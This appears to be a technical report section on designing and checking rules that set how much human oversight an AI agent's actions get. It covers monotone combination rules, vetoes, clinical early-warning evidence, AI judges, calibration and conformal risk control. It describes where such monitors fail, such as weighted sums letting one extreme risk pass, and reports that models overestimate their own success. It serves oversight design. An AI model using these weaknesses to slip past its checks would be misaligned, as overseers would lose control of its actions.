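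CERT/CC, a software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the same condition to tables that help organisations decide how urgently to fix a security flaw. CERT/CC's *Decision Points are Ordered Sets* explains that the scales need a direction but no defined distances between levels, so the condition suits ordinal ratings.

### Real and apparent violations

Suppose a rule requires approval to delete a table that has a day-old backup, but lets the agent delete the same table without oversight when there is no backup. Different priorities among risks can justify almost any order between the customer email and the refund, but they can't justify this rule, because deleting the table without a backup is worse on one signal and better on none.

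The argument for these rules holds only if a higher rating always means more risk. If it seems reasonable for a higher rating to lead to less oversight, someone may have coded the signal backwards. Confidence is easy to miscode because it can mean confidence that an action is correct or that a situation is dangerous. *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data* (2021) describes an algorithm that infers a signal's direction from cases people have already sorted, which could expose such mistakes.

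Some measurements can signal danger when they are either too low or too high. NEWS2, a score UK hospitals use to spot patients whose condition is getting worse, converts each measurement into points before adding them up. In the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a breathing rate of 12 to 20 breaths a minute scores 0, while rates of 8 or less and 25 or more both score 3.

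Signals can also interact. For patients with one type of respiratory failure, an oxygen saturation of 97% scores 0 if they are breathing ordinary air and 3 if they are receiving extra oxygen, which can harm them. A higher saturation can mean more risk or less, depending on the oxygen supply, so the score combines the two first. Similarly, deleting 1,000 files is usually worse than deleting 10, but not if the 1,000 are temporary files that the agent created. If the count includes only files the agent didn't create, a higher count again means more risk.

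### How many rules remain

Monotonicity eliminates most combination rules but leaves many. With the operations agent's three ratings and only two outcomes, run or ask for approval, there are 2⁶⁴ possible rules (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), and 232,848 of them are monotone. These include requiring approval for every action and requiring it for none. Multiplying the ratings is also monotone, although it gave the table deletion a lower score than the email or the refund.

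The ratings alone can't rank the email, the refund and the deletion, so a monotone rule that assigns level 0 to the log can give the other three any of the 64 possible combinations of levels. CERT/CC acknowledges that choosing a policy may require additional information. Cox's axioms for risk matrices provide some of that information, and boundaries based on expected loss provide more.

One way to guarantee that higher risk never leads to less oversight is to calculate a score that never falls when a risk rating rises, then set increasing score thresholds for stricter levels of oversight. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a model for monitoring and regulating AI risk, proves that with thresholds ordered this way, a higher risk estimate never leads to a weaker intervention. This still leaves open how to calculate the score.

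### Maximum and k-of-n

The maximum rule uses only the worst rating:

f = max(severity, irreversibility, likelihood of error) − 1

Subtracting 1 converts ratings of 1 to 4 into levels 0 to 3. Reading the log gets level 0 and the refund gets level 2. The customer email has a tiny expected loss but gets level 3 because it is irreversible, so it needs two approvals, as does deleting the production table.

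*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) takes the maximum of three measures of automation: how much authority the system has, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures. It justifies this on the grounds that any one of them can lead to unchecked harm. This is a good reason to use the maximum for signals that are each dangerous by themselves, but it doesn't apply to irreversibility, because an irreversible action can be trivial.

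The maximum uses only the order of the ratings, and a low rating on one signal can't offset a high one on another. It needs a common scale, so that a 3 for severity calls for as much oversight as a 3 for irreversibility. It also escalates more actions as a company adds signals. If each signal has a 10% chance of a top rating and the signals are independent, 10% of actions go to level 3 with one signal and 52% with seven.

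A k-of-n rule escalates when at least k of n signals reach their thresholds. With k = 1, any one signal is enough. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes a rule with k = 1 that escalates when the agent's situation is rare in past records, its next step is hard to predict, or a lot of money is at stake.

A higher k reduces unnecessary escalations. If the second-highest rating sets the operations agent's level (a 2-of-3 rule applied at each level), the email falls to level 1, and the refund and the deletion both get level 2. The danger is that one extreme rating has no effect unless a second signal supports it. An action rated 4 for severity and 1 for the other signals would run at level 0.

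Simple counts can still rank risks well. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) tested medical checklists in which every item counts for one point. Patients with higher scores generally had more adverse events. The only apparent exception was a lung data set, where patients who scored 0 had a slightly higher event rate than those who scored 1. But the checklist items came from a search for useful predictors, and a company's risk signals may not be as well chosen.

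### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each rating by a weight and compares the total with cut-offs. It is monotone as long as no weight is negative. Unlike the maximum, it depends on the distances between ratings, not just their order, and it lets low ratings on some signals fully offset a high rating on another.

Equal weights leave the email, refund and deletion tied at 8. Doubling the weight of severity gives them scores of 10, 11 and 12, which matches the order of their expected losses. But choosing this weight because it gives the right order requires already knowing the expected losses, and the same weight may rank other actions badly.

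*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes rating AI agents' actions from 0 to 100 with a weighted sum of scores on several risk dimensions, such as privacy and fairness. Under its sample cut-offs, actions that score below 30 are approved automatically and those that score 60 or more go to a person. If four dimensions have equal weights, an action with the worst possible score on one and no risk on the others totals 25, so it is approved automatically.

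Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address this by also measuring how unevenly the risk is spread. They suggest reviewing the outliers when the total is low but one or two risks dominate. However, using unevenness as a trigger can reduce oversight as risk rises. If the four scores are 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, the total is 15 and their concentration measure is 52. If the three zeros each rise to 0.1, the total rises to 22.5 but the concentration falls to 43. A company that reviewed low-scoring actions only when the concentration was above 50 would stop reviewing this action even though it had become riskier. Reviewing any action whose highest single score exceeds a limit would catch dominant risks without this problem.

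Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, works out when a weighted sum allows no compensation at all. The result is for signals that are either on or off, and it compares the sum with a rule that refuses an action if any signal is on. If each signal is the only one on in at least one case, the two rules agree on every case exactly when:

0 < refusal threshold ≤ smallest weight

The proof has two cases. If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any single signal reaches it. If the threshold is higher than some signal's weight, an action that triggers only that signal passes the weighted sum but not the other rule.

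Zabolotnii tested both rules on constructed file changes by a programming agent. The weighted sum used weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, based on an example in a software vendor's documentation. No single signal could reach the threshold. The sum allowed 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. The final version of the any-signal rule allowed none of these 87 changes, but it refused two of 87 acceptable ones, while the sum refused none. A sum with a low enough threshold made the same decisions as the any-signal rule.

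These results come from the cases that Zabolotnii used to improve the detectors. On 79 harmful cases that another company's model wrote without seeing the detectors, the any-signal rule and the low-threshold sum both allowed the same 35. Improving the combination rule doesn't help when no signal detects the risk.

### Vetoes and the NEWS2 score

A veto limits compensation without giving up the sum. It sets a minimum level for certain ratings, and the action gets whichever level is higher:

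f = max(level from the sum, level from the veto)

Combining a sum of ratings with a veto is monotone because raising a rating can't lower the sum or remove the veto. Suppose the operations agent's cut-offs give level 0 to sums of 3 to 5, level 1 to sums of 6 to 8, level 2 to 9 or 10, and level 3 to 11 or 12. The email, refund and deletion all get level 1. Adding a veto that sends every action with a severity of 4 to level 3 changes only the deletion's level.

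*Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) describes a design with a stricter veto. The system uses a weighted sum to route cases, but the agent can't act if it doesn't have consent, someone lacks the right role or approval, or the data are too poor. In those cases, the system refuses the action, asks for clarification or passes the case to a person.

NEWS2 combines a sum with a veto, and there are years of evidence on what the veto adds. It gives 0 to 3 points for each of six measurements, including pulse and blood pressure, and 2 more points if the patient is receiving oxygen. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent response, and 7 or more for an urgent or emergency response by a team with critical care skills. Under the veto, a score of 3 on any one measurement triggers a review even if the total is below 5.

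According to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), the score's designers added the single-value trigger because they worried that staff might overlook one extreme measurement if the total was low. In the 2012 version, a score of 3 on a single measurement triggered the same response as a total of 5.

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, examined that choice using 942,887 sets of measurements from a hospital trust in Portsmouth, counting deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care within 24 hours. Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)*, studied 3,990 emergency patients in Sheffield, 164 of whom needed time-critical treatment. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance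 of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, monitored 511 frail older patients in Belgium for deterioration within 12 hours.

| Study | Measure | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues | Escalations per day | 220 | 307 |
| Jarvis and colleagues | Adverse outcomes detected per day | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Goodacre and colleagues | False alarms | 245 | 428 |
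| Goodacre and colleagues | Patients detected, out of 164 | 85 | 98 |
| Baeyens and colleagues | Alerts | 523 | 879 |
| Baeyens and colleagues | Share of pre-deterioration measurements detected | 30.3% | 35.7% |

Each additional detection took nearly 1,000 more escalations in Portsmouth and 14 more false alarms in Sheffield. The studies counted different things, but one likely reason for the gap is that the total alone already caught 94% of the adverse outcomes in Portsmouth, which left little for a veto to add, and only 52% of the urgent cases in Sheffield.

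Jarvis and colleagues also found that a total of 5 carried about four times the risk of a total of 3 that came from one measurement. A total of 4 without any single 3 also seemed riskier than a single 3, though the difference could be due to chance, yet it triggered nothing. The veto was therefore too sensitive compared with the sum, but this doesn't violate monotonicity, because neither patient is at least as ill as the other on every measurement. The comparison may understate the risk of a single extreme value, because staff might have noticed and treated those patients sooner.

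The Royal College of Physicians responded by giving a single 3 its own level. *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) now ranks it as "low–medium" risk, below a total of 5, and the patient's medical team reviews the case and decides whether to escalate it further. Jarvis and colleagues suggest instead triggering only on more extreme values, chosen so that the risk is about the same as at a total of 5. A company with enough incident data could set its vetoes the same way.

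Other evidence is more favourable to single-value triggers. *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* compared the two approaches in 1,586 emergency patients. The single-parameter system had the strongest association with death and with critical care in the emergency department, although both methods predicted outcomes poorly. In *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, single-value alarms gave early warning of 13 of 15 complications and produced two alarms per patient per day. A total score of 5 or more gave early warning of 27% of complications and produced 0.1 alarms per patient per day. But the alarms came from continuous sensors and the total scores from nurses' occasional measurements, so measurement frequency explains part of the difference.

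All these studies tested whether a score predicts harm, not whether using it prevents harm. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that reviews and randomised trials have found no clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores.

### Lookup tables, Sugeno integrals and outranking methods

A monotone lookup table lists an oversight level for every combination of ratings. The risk graphs used in industrial safety are decision trees, but they are equivalent to tables of this kind because, as CERT/CC points out, a decision tree and a table can represent the same function, whatever order the tree considers the signals in. A table uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't need a common scale. It can also represent interactions between signals directly. In CERT/CC's worked example with two inputs, the highest value on one input and the lowest on the other gives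 the second of four outcomes, and only the highest value on both gives the fourth.

Whoever writes a table decides how much compensation to allow in each cell. With four possible ratings per signal, a table has 64 cells for three signals and 16,384 for seven. Monotonicity makes the work easier, because once a company decides that an action with ratings of 2, 2 and 2 needs level 2, the other 26 combinations with no rating below 2 need at least level 2 as well.

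The Sugeno integral has fewer settings. Someone gives each group of signals a cap, which is the highest result that the group can produce without help from other signals. Adding a signal to a group can't lower its cap. The formula is:

f = highest value, over all groups, of min(cap of the group, lowest rating in the group)

Suppose severity has a cap of 4, whether alone or in a group, while irreversibility and likelihood of error have caps of 2 each alone and 3 together. The email's irreversibility of 4 then counts as only 2, and no other group gives the email a higher score, so its result is 2. The refund gets 3 and the deletion gets 4. Subtracting 1 gives levels 1, 2 and 3. An action with a severity of 1 can still reach level 2 if it is both irreversible and likely to be wrong.

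The Sugeno integral is a kind of weighted median, as *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) explains, and the maximum is the special case in which every signal alone has the highest cap. It suits ordinal ratings well. *Congruences and the discrete Sugeno integrals on bounded distributive lattices* (2018) considers converting scores from 0 to 1 into categories such as "low" and "high". Sugeno integrals are the only standard aggregation functions on that scale for which the categories of the inputs always determine the category of the result. Like the maximum, though, they need a common scale for all the signals.

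Sugeno integrals can also hide real differences. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) shows that they violate the sure-thing principle, which holds that whatever two options have in common shouldn't affect which one is better. Under the maximum, for example, an action with ratings of 3, 1 and 1 gets level 2, and one with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 gets level 1. If both become completely irreversible, both get level 3, and the difference in severity no longer affects the level.

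Outranking methods such as ELECTRE TRI compare an action with each level's profile, which is a set of limits on the signals. MR-Sort, a simpler version, gives each signal a weight. An action qualifies for a level if the signals within that level's limits have enough total weight, and it gets the lowest level it qualifies for. Suppose severity has a weight of 0.5, the other two signals have 0.25 each, and an action needs 0.75 to qualify. The limits are 2 on every signal for level 0, 3 on every signal for level 1, and 3 on severity and 4 on the other two for level 2.

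The email is within the level 0 limits on severity and likelihood of error, which together have a weight of 0.75, so it is sent without oversight even though it is irreversible. The refund gets level 1. The deletion gets level 3 because its severity is above every limit. A company that didn't want the other criteria to outweigh irreversibility could add a veto against level 0 for any action with an irreversibility rating of 4, which would move the email to level 1.

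*A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) confirms that these methods are monotone. MR-Sort considers only whether each rating is within its limit, so an especially low rating does no more to offset a high one than a barely acceptable rating does. However, several acceptable ratings can outvote an extreme one. The full ELECTRE TRI method also considers how far each value is from the limit, so the distances between values must be meaningful.

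The rules above give the four actions these levels:

| Rule | Uses only order | Compensation | A: log | B: email | C: refund | D: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Yes | None | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | Yes | One extreme rating can be outvoted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum with cut-offs | No | Full | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum with a veto | No | Full below the veto | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Sugeno integral | Yes | Depends on the caps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
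| MR-Sort, no veto | Yes | Some ratings can be outvoted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The Sugeno integral and MR-Sort agree best with expected loss here, but only because their settings suit these four actions. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) advises against asking people for weights directly, because the same weights mean different things in different models. It is better to ask how they would classify particular cases, such as whether an action may run unwatched if it is acceptable on severity and likelihood but not on irreversibility.

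Ersek Uyanık finds that the number and difficulty of these questions are the main obstacle in practice. Hansel's method minimizes the worst-case number of questions, but with seven signals it can still take 70 to determine which groups of signals are sufficient for one boundary.

### Learned rules and AI judges

A model can also learn the rule from past decisions. *Semi-supervised Clustering with Two Types of Background Knowledge* (2023) distinguishes soft monotone models, which are designed to keep violations few, from hard ones, which never produce any. Only a hard model guarantees that more risk never means less oversight. Depending on the model, learned rules can use order or distances and allow any amount of compensation. They need examples, which, like an agent's track record, are scarcest for rare actions.

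A lookup table is easy to test because a program can check every cell. The program only has to compare combinations that differ by one step on one signal, since any larger increase is a series of such steps. With three signals and four ratings, this takes 144 comparisons instead of 936.

For an AI judge that reads a description of each action, there is no complete table to check. A tester can instead collect cases, find the ordered pairs (pairs in which one case is at least as risky on every signal and riskier on at least one), and calculate:

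violation rate = ordered pairs in which the riskier case gets a lower level ÷ all ordered pairs

How much a monotonicity check tests depends on how many pairs of cases are comparable. *Monotonic classification* (2018) defines a data set as monotone if every pair of cases is either in the right order or impossible to compare, so a data set with no comparable pairs passes automatically. Among the operations agent's four actions, only three of the six pairs are comparable, and all three include the log. If ratings are independent and spread evenly from 1 to 4, about 47% of random pairs are comparable with three signals, but only about 7% with seven.

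Constructed pairs avoid this shortage. The tester takes one proposed action, changes a single fact (for example, "day-old backup" becomes "no backup"), and has the judge assess both versions. Repeating each assessment shows whether a reversal is consistent or random. With pairs from real logs, a reversal may also mean that the judge noticed something the ratings left out.

AI judges make this type of error in other tasks. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tested whether judges were right more often when they reported higher confidence. It measured the share of pairs of confidence thresholds that were in the wrong order, where 0 is perfect order and about 0.5 is random. For one model on a summarisation data set, this share rose from 0.14 to 0.34 as the model had more candidates to choose from. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes another inconsistency, in which a judge scores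 one answer higher than another but doesn't prefer it in a direct comparison.

A low average can hide many inconsistent cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), the judge's preferences were inconsistent at least once on nearly half of the documents, even though the average violation rate could be under 5%. The paper recommends reporting the share of documents with any violation as well as the average. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts the fewest preferences that must change to make a judge's ranking consistent. The same count would work for oversight levels, and it distinguishes one badly misjudged case from a judge with no stable order.

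A company can repair violations upward by giving each case the highest level found among cases no riskier than it:

g(y) = max of f(x) over all x ≤ y

Suppose a judge assigns oversight level 2 to an action with risk ratings of 2, 2 and 2, but only level 1 to one with ratings of 3, 2 and 2. One repair is to give each action the highest level the judge assigns to any case whose ratings are all equal to or lower than its own. This raises the second action to level 2. The repaired rule is always monotone, because raising a rating can only add cases to take the maximum from. The repair never lowers a level, and it raises levels only as much as needed to make the rule monotone.

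*Label Noise Filtering Techniques to Improve Monotonic Classification* (2018) describes a classifier that uses the same formula to set a lower limit on a new case's category. The upper limit is the lowest category among cases at least as risky, and the classifier picks a category at random if the two limits conflict. For oversight, it would be safer to resolve conflicts by using the lower limit, which is the upward repair.

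The repair can spread one overcautious judgement to many other cases. If the judge mistakenly gives level 3 to an action with ratings of 1, 2 and 1, the repair gives at least level 3 to every combination with an irreversibility of 2 or more, which is 48 of the 64. A person should therefore review the cases that cause the most increases before the company applies the repair. Another method in the same paper limits the spread by changing the level of as few combinations as possible, but it may lower some levels that were right.

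### Missing and correlated signals

Some signals, such as the age of a backup, will be missing when an agent proposes an action. If the system treats a missing signal as low risk, a broken sensor can reduce oversight. Baeyens and colleagues did this in part of their analysis, scoring some missing measurements as 0, the same as normal ones. In the Sheffield hospital, the computer system produced no score until staff had entered every measurement, and it gave 3 points to any recorded value of zero. Goodacre and colleagues then checked whether those zeros were real or came from faulty equipment.

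Zabolotnii treats an unknown result on a mandatory check as a failure, which blocks the action. This is the safest default, but it isn't always right. In Sheffield, staff often recorded no score because a patient didn't seem at risk, and only 6.8% of the patients without a score were admitted. Treating every missing score as the worst possible score would have sent doctors too many patients with minor injuries. A company therefore needs to know whether a signal is missing because someone decided it wasn't needed or because the system failed to get it.

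With a monotone rule, a program can work out whether a missing signal matters. It calculates the level once with the lowest possible rating and once with the highest, and the true level must be between the two. If the likelihood of error is missing for the table deletion, the maximum rule gives level 3 either way, so the program doesn't need that rating. With the unweighted sum, the total could be anywhere from 8 to 11, which covers levels 1 to 3 under the cut-offs used earlier. The program should then look for the missing rating or use the higher level.

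Averaging creates another problem because a new risk can lower the total. Suppose four equally weighted dimensions in Satta Chiris and Mishra's method each score 0.7, for a total of 70 out of 100. If a model then identifies four more dimensions that each score 0.1, the total falls to 40, and the action no longer automatically goes to a person, even though it is no safer. Fixing the list of dimensions prevents this, as does limiting the weight of new ones. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest a 10% limit, as an example, for risks specific to one action.

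Correlated signals don't break monotonicity, but they change how much each risk counts. If severity and irreversibility ratings overlap, a sum counts the same loss twice, and the two ratings can trigger a 2-of-3 rule without independent support. Duplicate signals don't change the maximum, and correlation makes it less likely to escalate too often. If the seven signals in the earlier example were perfectly correlated, the maximum would send 10% of actions to level 3 instead of 52%.

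Some correlation comes from the person or model doing the rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI models that score essays, examines the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one trait affects the ratings of others. A model might likewise rate an action high on severity, irreversibility and likelihood of error because the action sounds alarming. A tester can check for this by changing only what the description says about a backup and seeing whether the likelihood-of-error rating also changes.

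If two signals measure much the same thing, a company can merge them before combining them with the rest, or reduce their weights in a sum. In a Sugeno integral, it can give the pair a cap no higher than the stronger signal's own cap, so agreement between them adds nothing. But severity and irreversibility sometimes differ, as they do for the customer email, and merging them would hide why the email needs less oversight than its irreversibility suggests.

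## Checking risk estimates and assigned levels against outcomes

A monotone rule still assigns the wrong levels if the risk estimates behind it are wrong. A company can find this out only by comparing the estimates with what its agent's actions turn out to do. When the estimates are probabilities, the usual test is calibration: among actions with an estimated 5% probability of error, about 5% should prove to be wrong. (Engineers use the same word for fitting a risk graph to a tolerable risk, which is a separate job.)

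### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model estimates the probability of error for 1,000 of the operations agent's actions, and the company later checks every one. A reliability table groups the actions by estimate:

| Estimated probability of error | Actions | Wrong actions | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| 5% | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Higher estimates go with higher error rates, so the estimates rank the actions sensibly. But all three are far too low, which affects how much oversight an action gets. An action that could lose $400 and has an estimate of 1% appears to have an expected loss of $4. That is under the company's limit of $10 per action, so the action runs at level 0. At the actual error rate of 4%, its expected loss is $16, which is over the limit.

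Expected calibration error is the average gap between the estimates and the actual rates, weighted by the number of actions. Here it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.8 percentage points. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong action has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and this table gives 0.75.

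Dividing every estimate by ten would make the calibration even worse but leave the AUROC at 0.75. A model that gave every action the overall error rate of 10.9% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help decide which actions need a person.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports on a classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Its scores separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but with a threshold carried over from a different setting, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) was 50%, no better than guessing. Changing only the threshold raised balanced accuracy to 97.2%.

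The standard measure of calibration also works poorly for rare harms. *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates the risk that a chatbot's reply will turn out unsafe, sorts estimates into ten equally wide bins. If nearly all of an agent's actions have an estimated probability of serious harm below 10%, nearly all of them fall in the lowest bin. An estimate of 0.01% when the true probability is 1% then adds less than one percentage point to the measured error, even though the estimate is 100 times too low. Bins that each cover a factor of ten, such as 0.01% to 0.1%, would make such errors visible.

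### How well models predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked a second copy of the same model how likely each finished solution was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
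| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were much too high and barely distinguished good work from bad. Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the confidence of the model reviewing it. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

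Asking several models didn't help much either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If a company uses a second model to confirm the first model's estimate, both may therefore make the same mistake.

The newer models that have replaced these three show the same pattern. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model tested on command-line tasks overestimated its chance of success before starting. Predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence and found that all three gave inflated figures that were still useful for ranking.

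Language models can do better when they estimate a rate for a group of cases and have data on similar ones. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of models estimated an AI agent's success rate on cybersecurity tests from the results of other agents, with a calibration error of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This suggests that a company should take the error rate for each type of action from its logs and use the agent's own estimate only to adjust it.

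Training can improve some of an agent's risk estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched its results in text-based games. The model got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An oversight system needs both abilities, because an action that is generally safe, such as deleting a table, may still be wrong in a particular case. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use features of everything the agent did during a task, and report better calibration and ranking than other methods on eight benchmarks. However, part of that record doesn't exist yet when an oversight system has to decide on an early action.

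All these studies except *Scalable Delphi* measure confidence in finishing a task. A failed task is often harmless, and an agent can do damage while finishing its task, so none of these figures is an error rate for individual actions.

### Recalibration and conformal risk control

The simplest way to fix a miscalibrated risk score is to learn a correction from past outcomes. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into the frequency of errors seen at that score. In *NEXUS* (2026), it reduced the calibration error of a risk score for agents' plans by a factor of about 6.5 on 428 synthetic plans.

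Kaddour and colleagues used it to reduce GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would usually leave an error of several hundredths, so they probably fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't improve their AUROC, which was only 0.58. With an AUROC that low, the corrected scores would mostly be close to the average success rate of 35%. They would be well calibrated but would hardly help in choosing what to review.

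Conformal risk control skips the probabilities and sets the boundary directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that it keeps the average loss below a chosen target, even if the score is poor. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone. The company collects n past actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and picks the highest risk score at which an action may still run unattended, provided that:

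(harmful actions that would have run + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 labelled actions and a target of 1%, the boundary can let through at most nine harmful ones. With fewer than 99 labelled actions, no boundary qualifies, so every action needs review. The guarantee holds even if the risk score is poor, but the boundary then has to be lower, so people must review more harmless actions.

Feng and colleagues describe a 1% target as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula applies the target to all proposed actions. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and only 100 run unattended, ten of those 100, or 10%, can be harmful without exceeding the target. Controlling harm per proposed action is still sensible for a company with a yearly loss limit.

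The guarantee is also an average over the labelled data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so a company whose labelled past actions happened to be unusually harmless can end up with a boundary that is too loose. An overall target can hide a concentrated risk. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of an agent paying an invoice, where an attacker needs to change only one field of the request. The paper sets separate limits for the different kinds of field.

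Counting harmful actions gives a bad email the same weight as a deleted database. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues also works with losses in dollars, as long as there is a maximum loss and stricter boundaries never increase the loss. The second condition fails if, for example, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database does more damage than letting it finish. With dollar losses, the maximum loss replaces the "+ 1" in the formula. For the operations agent, with a limit of $10 per action and a possible loss of $200,000, the company would need at least $200,000 ÷ $10 − 1 = 19,999 labelled actions, and that many would be enough only if none of the actions that ran had caused any loss.

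No method can meet a strict target with an error-prone agent and few escalations. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of cases that a system must hand over to keep the error rate among the rest at or below a target:

minimum share = (overall error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

GPT-5.2 Codex failed 65% of its programming tasks. To fail only 10% of the tasks it keeps, it would have to hand over at least (0.65 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 61% of its tasks, even with a perfect risk score.

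### When the model or the tasks change

The conformal guarantee assumes that new actions and the labelled ones are drawn at random from the same pool. A new model version, tool or customer can violate this assumption. Kotte set thresholds for six language models on one dataset and applied them to another. In 16 of these transfers, the model's error rate on the new data would have been above the target without a threshold, and in 14 of them it was still above the target with one. A method that adjusts the threshold after each result failed just as often, although it worked well when the data changed gradually.

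Feng and colleagues tested their system on phone tasks that people had written independently of its training and calibration data. On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, the harm rate was 4.37% with the system and 3.58% for the phone agent AutoGLM without it, so the guarantee didn't extend to these tasks. The system handled 79.8% of the tasks correctly, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM alone.

If only the mix of actions changes, a company can give more weight to labelled actions of the types that have become more common. This doesn't help if a new model makes different mistakes on the same type of action, or if training against the risk score changes what the score means. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports that a method designed to stay within its targets at every moment did so in all 20 repeated runs on medical questions while the model was being updated.

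A simpler precaution is to recheck or discard test results when the system changes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register of the model, prompts, tools and controls that each test result depends on. If a result depends critically on the model, a patch to the model requires a person to confirm the result, a minor update requires a new test, and a major change invalidates the result. R-BED is a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves those decisions.

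### Harms too rare to count

Even if nothing changes, a company may never see enough cases of serious harm to estimate how often it happens. If n actions run and none does harm, the highest plausible rate of harm at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no harm in n actions, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%.

| Rate to rule out | Harm-free actions needed (exact) | Rule of three |
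|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

The operations agent's table deletion could cost $200,000, so it meets the $10 limit only if the probability of error is at most 0.005%. Confirming this would take about 60,000 deletions without a mistake, or about 95,000 with a single mistake. The agent takes 10,000 actions a year, so it would need six years to reach 60,000 deletions even if it did nothing but delete tables.

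The rule also assumes that the actions are independent and typical of future ones. If one script deletes 500 similar tables, its 500 successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to 500.

### Outcomes that review hides

Frequent harms can be hard to count too, because review prevents some of them. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, each with an estimated 1% chance of being wrong, and reviewers stop the ten that are wrong. The log then contains no harmful deletions. Someone who compares the estimate with the log might conclude that the estimate was too high and remove the approval step that prevented the harm.

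*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions to explain what statisticians call the problem of selective labels. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released, so the records can't show whether a prediction that they would reoffend was right. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a published score can also change how people behave, and therefore the outcomes.

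The problem gets worse if the system learns from its own records. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) points out that if a model wrongly blocks a type of action, it never gets the result that would correct the error. Adding some randomness to the choice among actions that pass the threshold doesn't help, because actions below it still never run.

More data of the same kind can't solve this. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example where only a quarter of outcomes are known, and half of those are bad. One model predicts that every case will turn out well, and another predicts that every case will turn out badly. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the first model is wrong in 12.5% of cases and the second in 87.5%. If they are all bad, these figures are reversed. The records are the same in both situations, however many there are.

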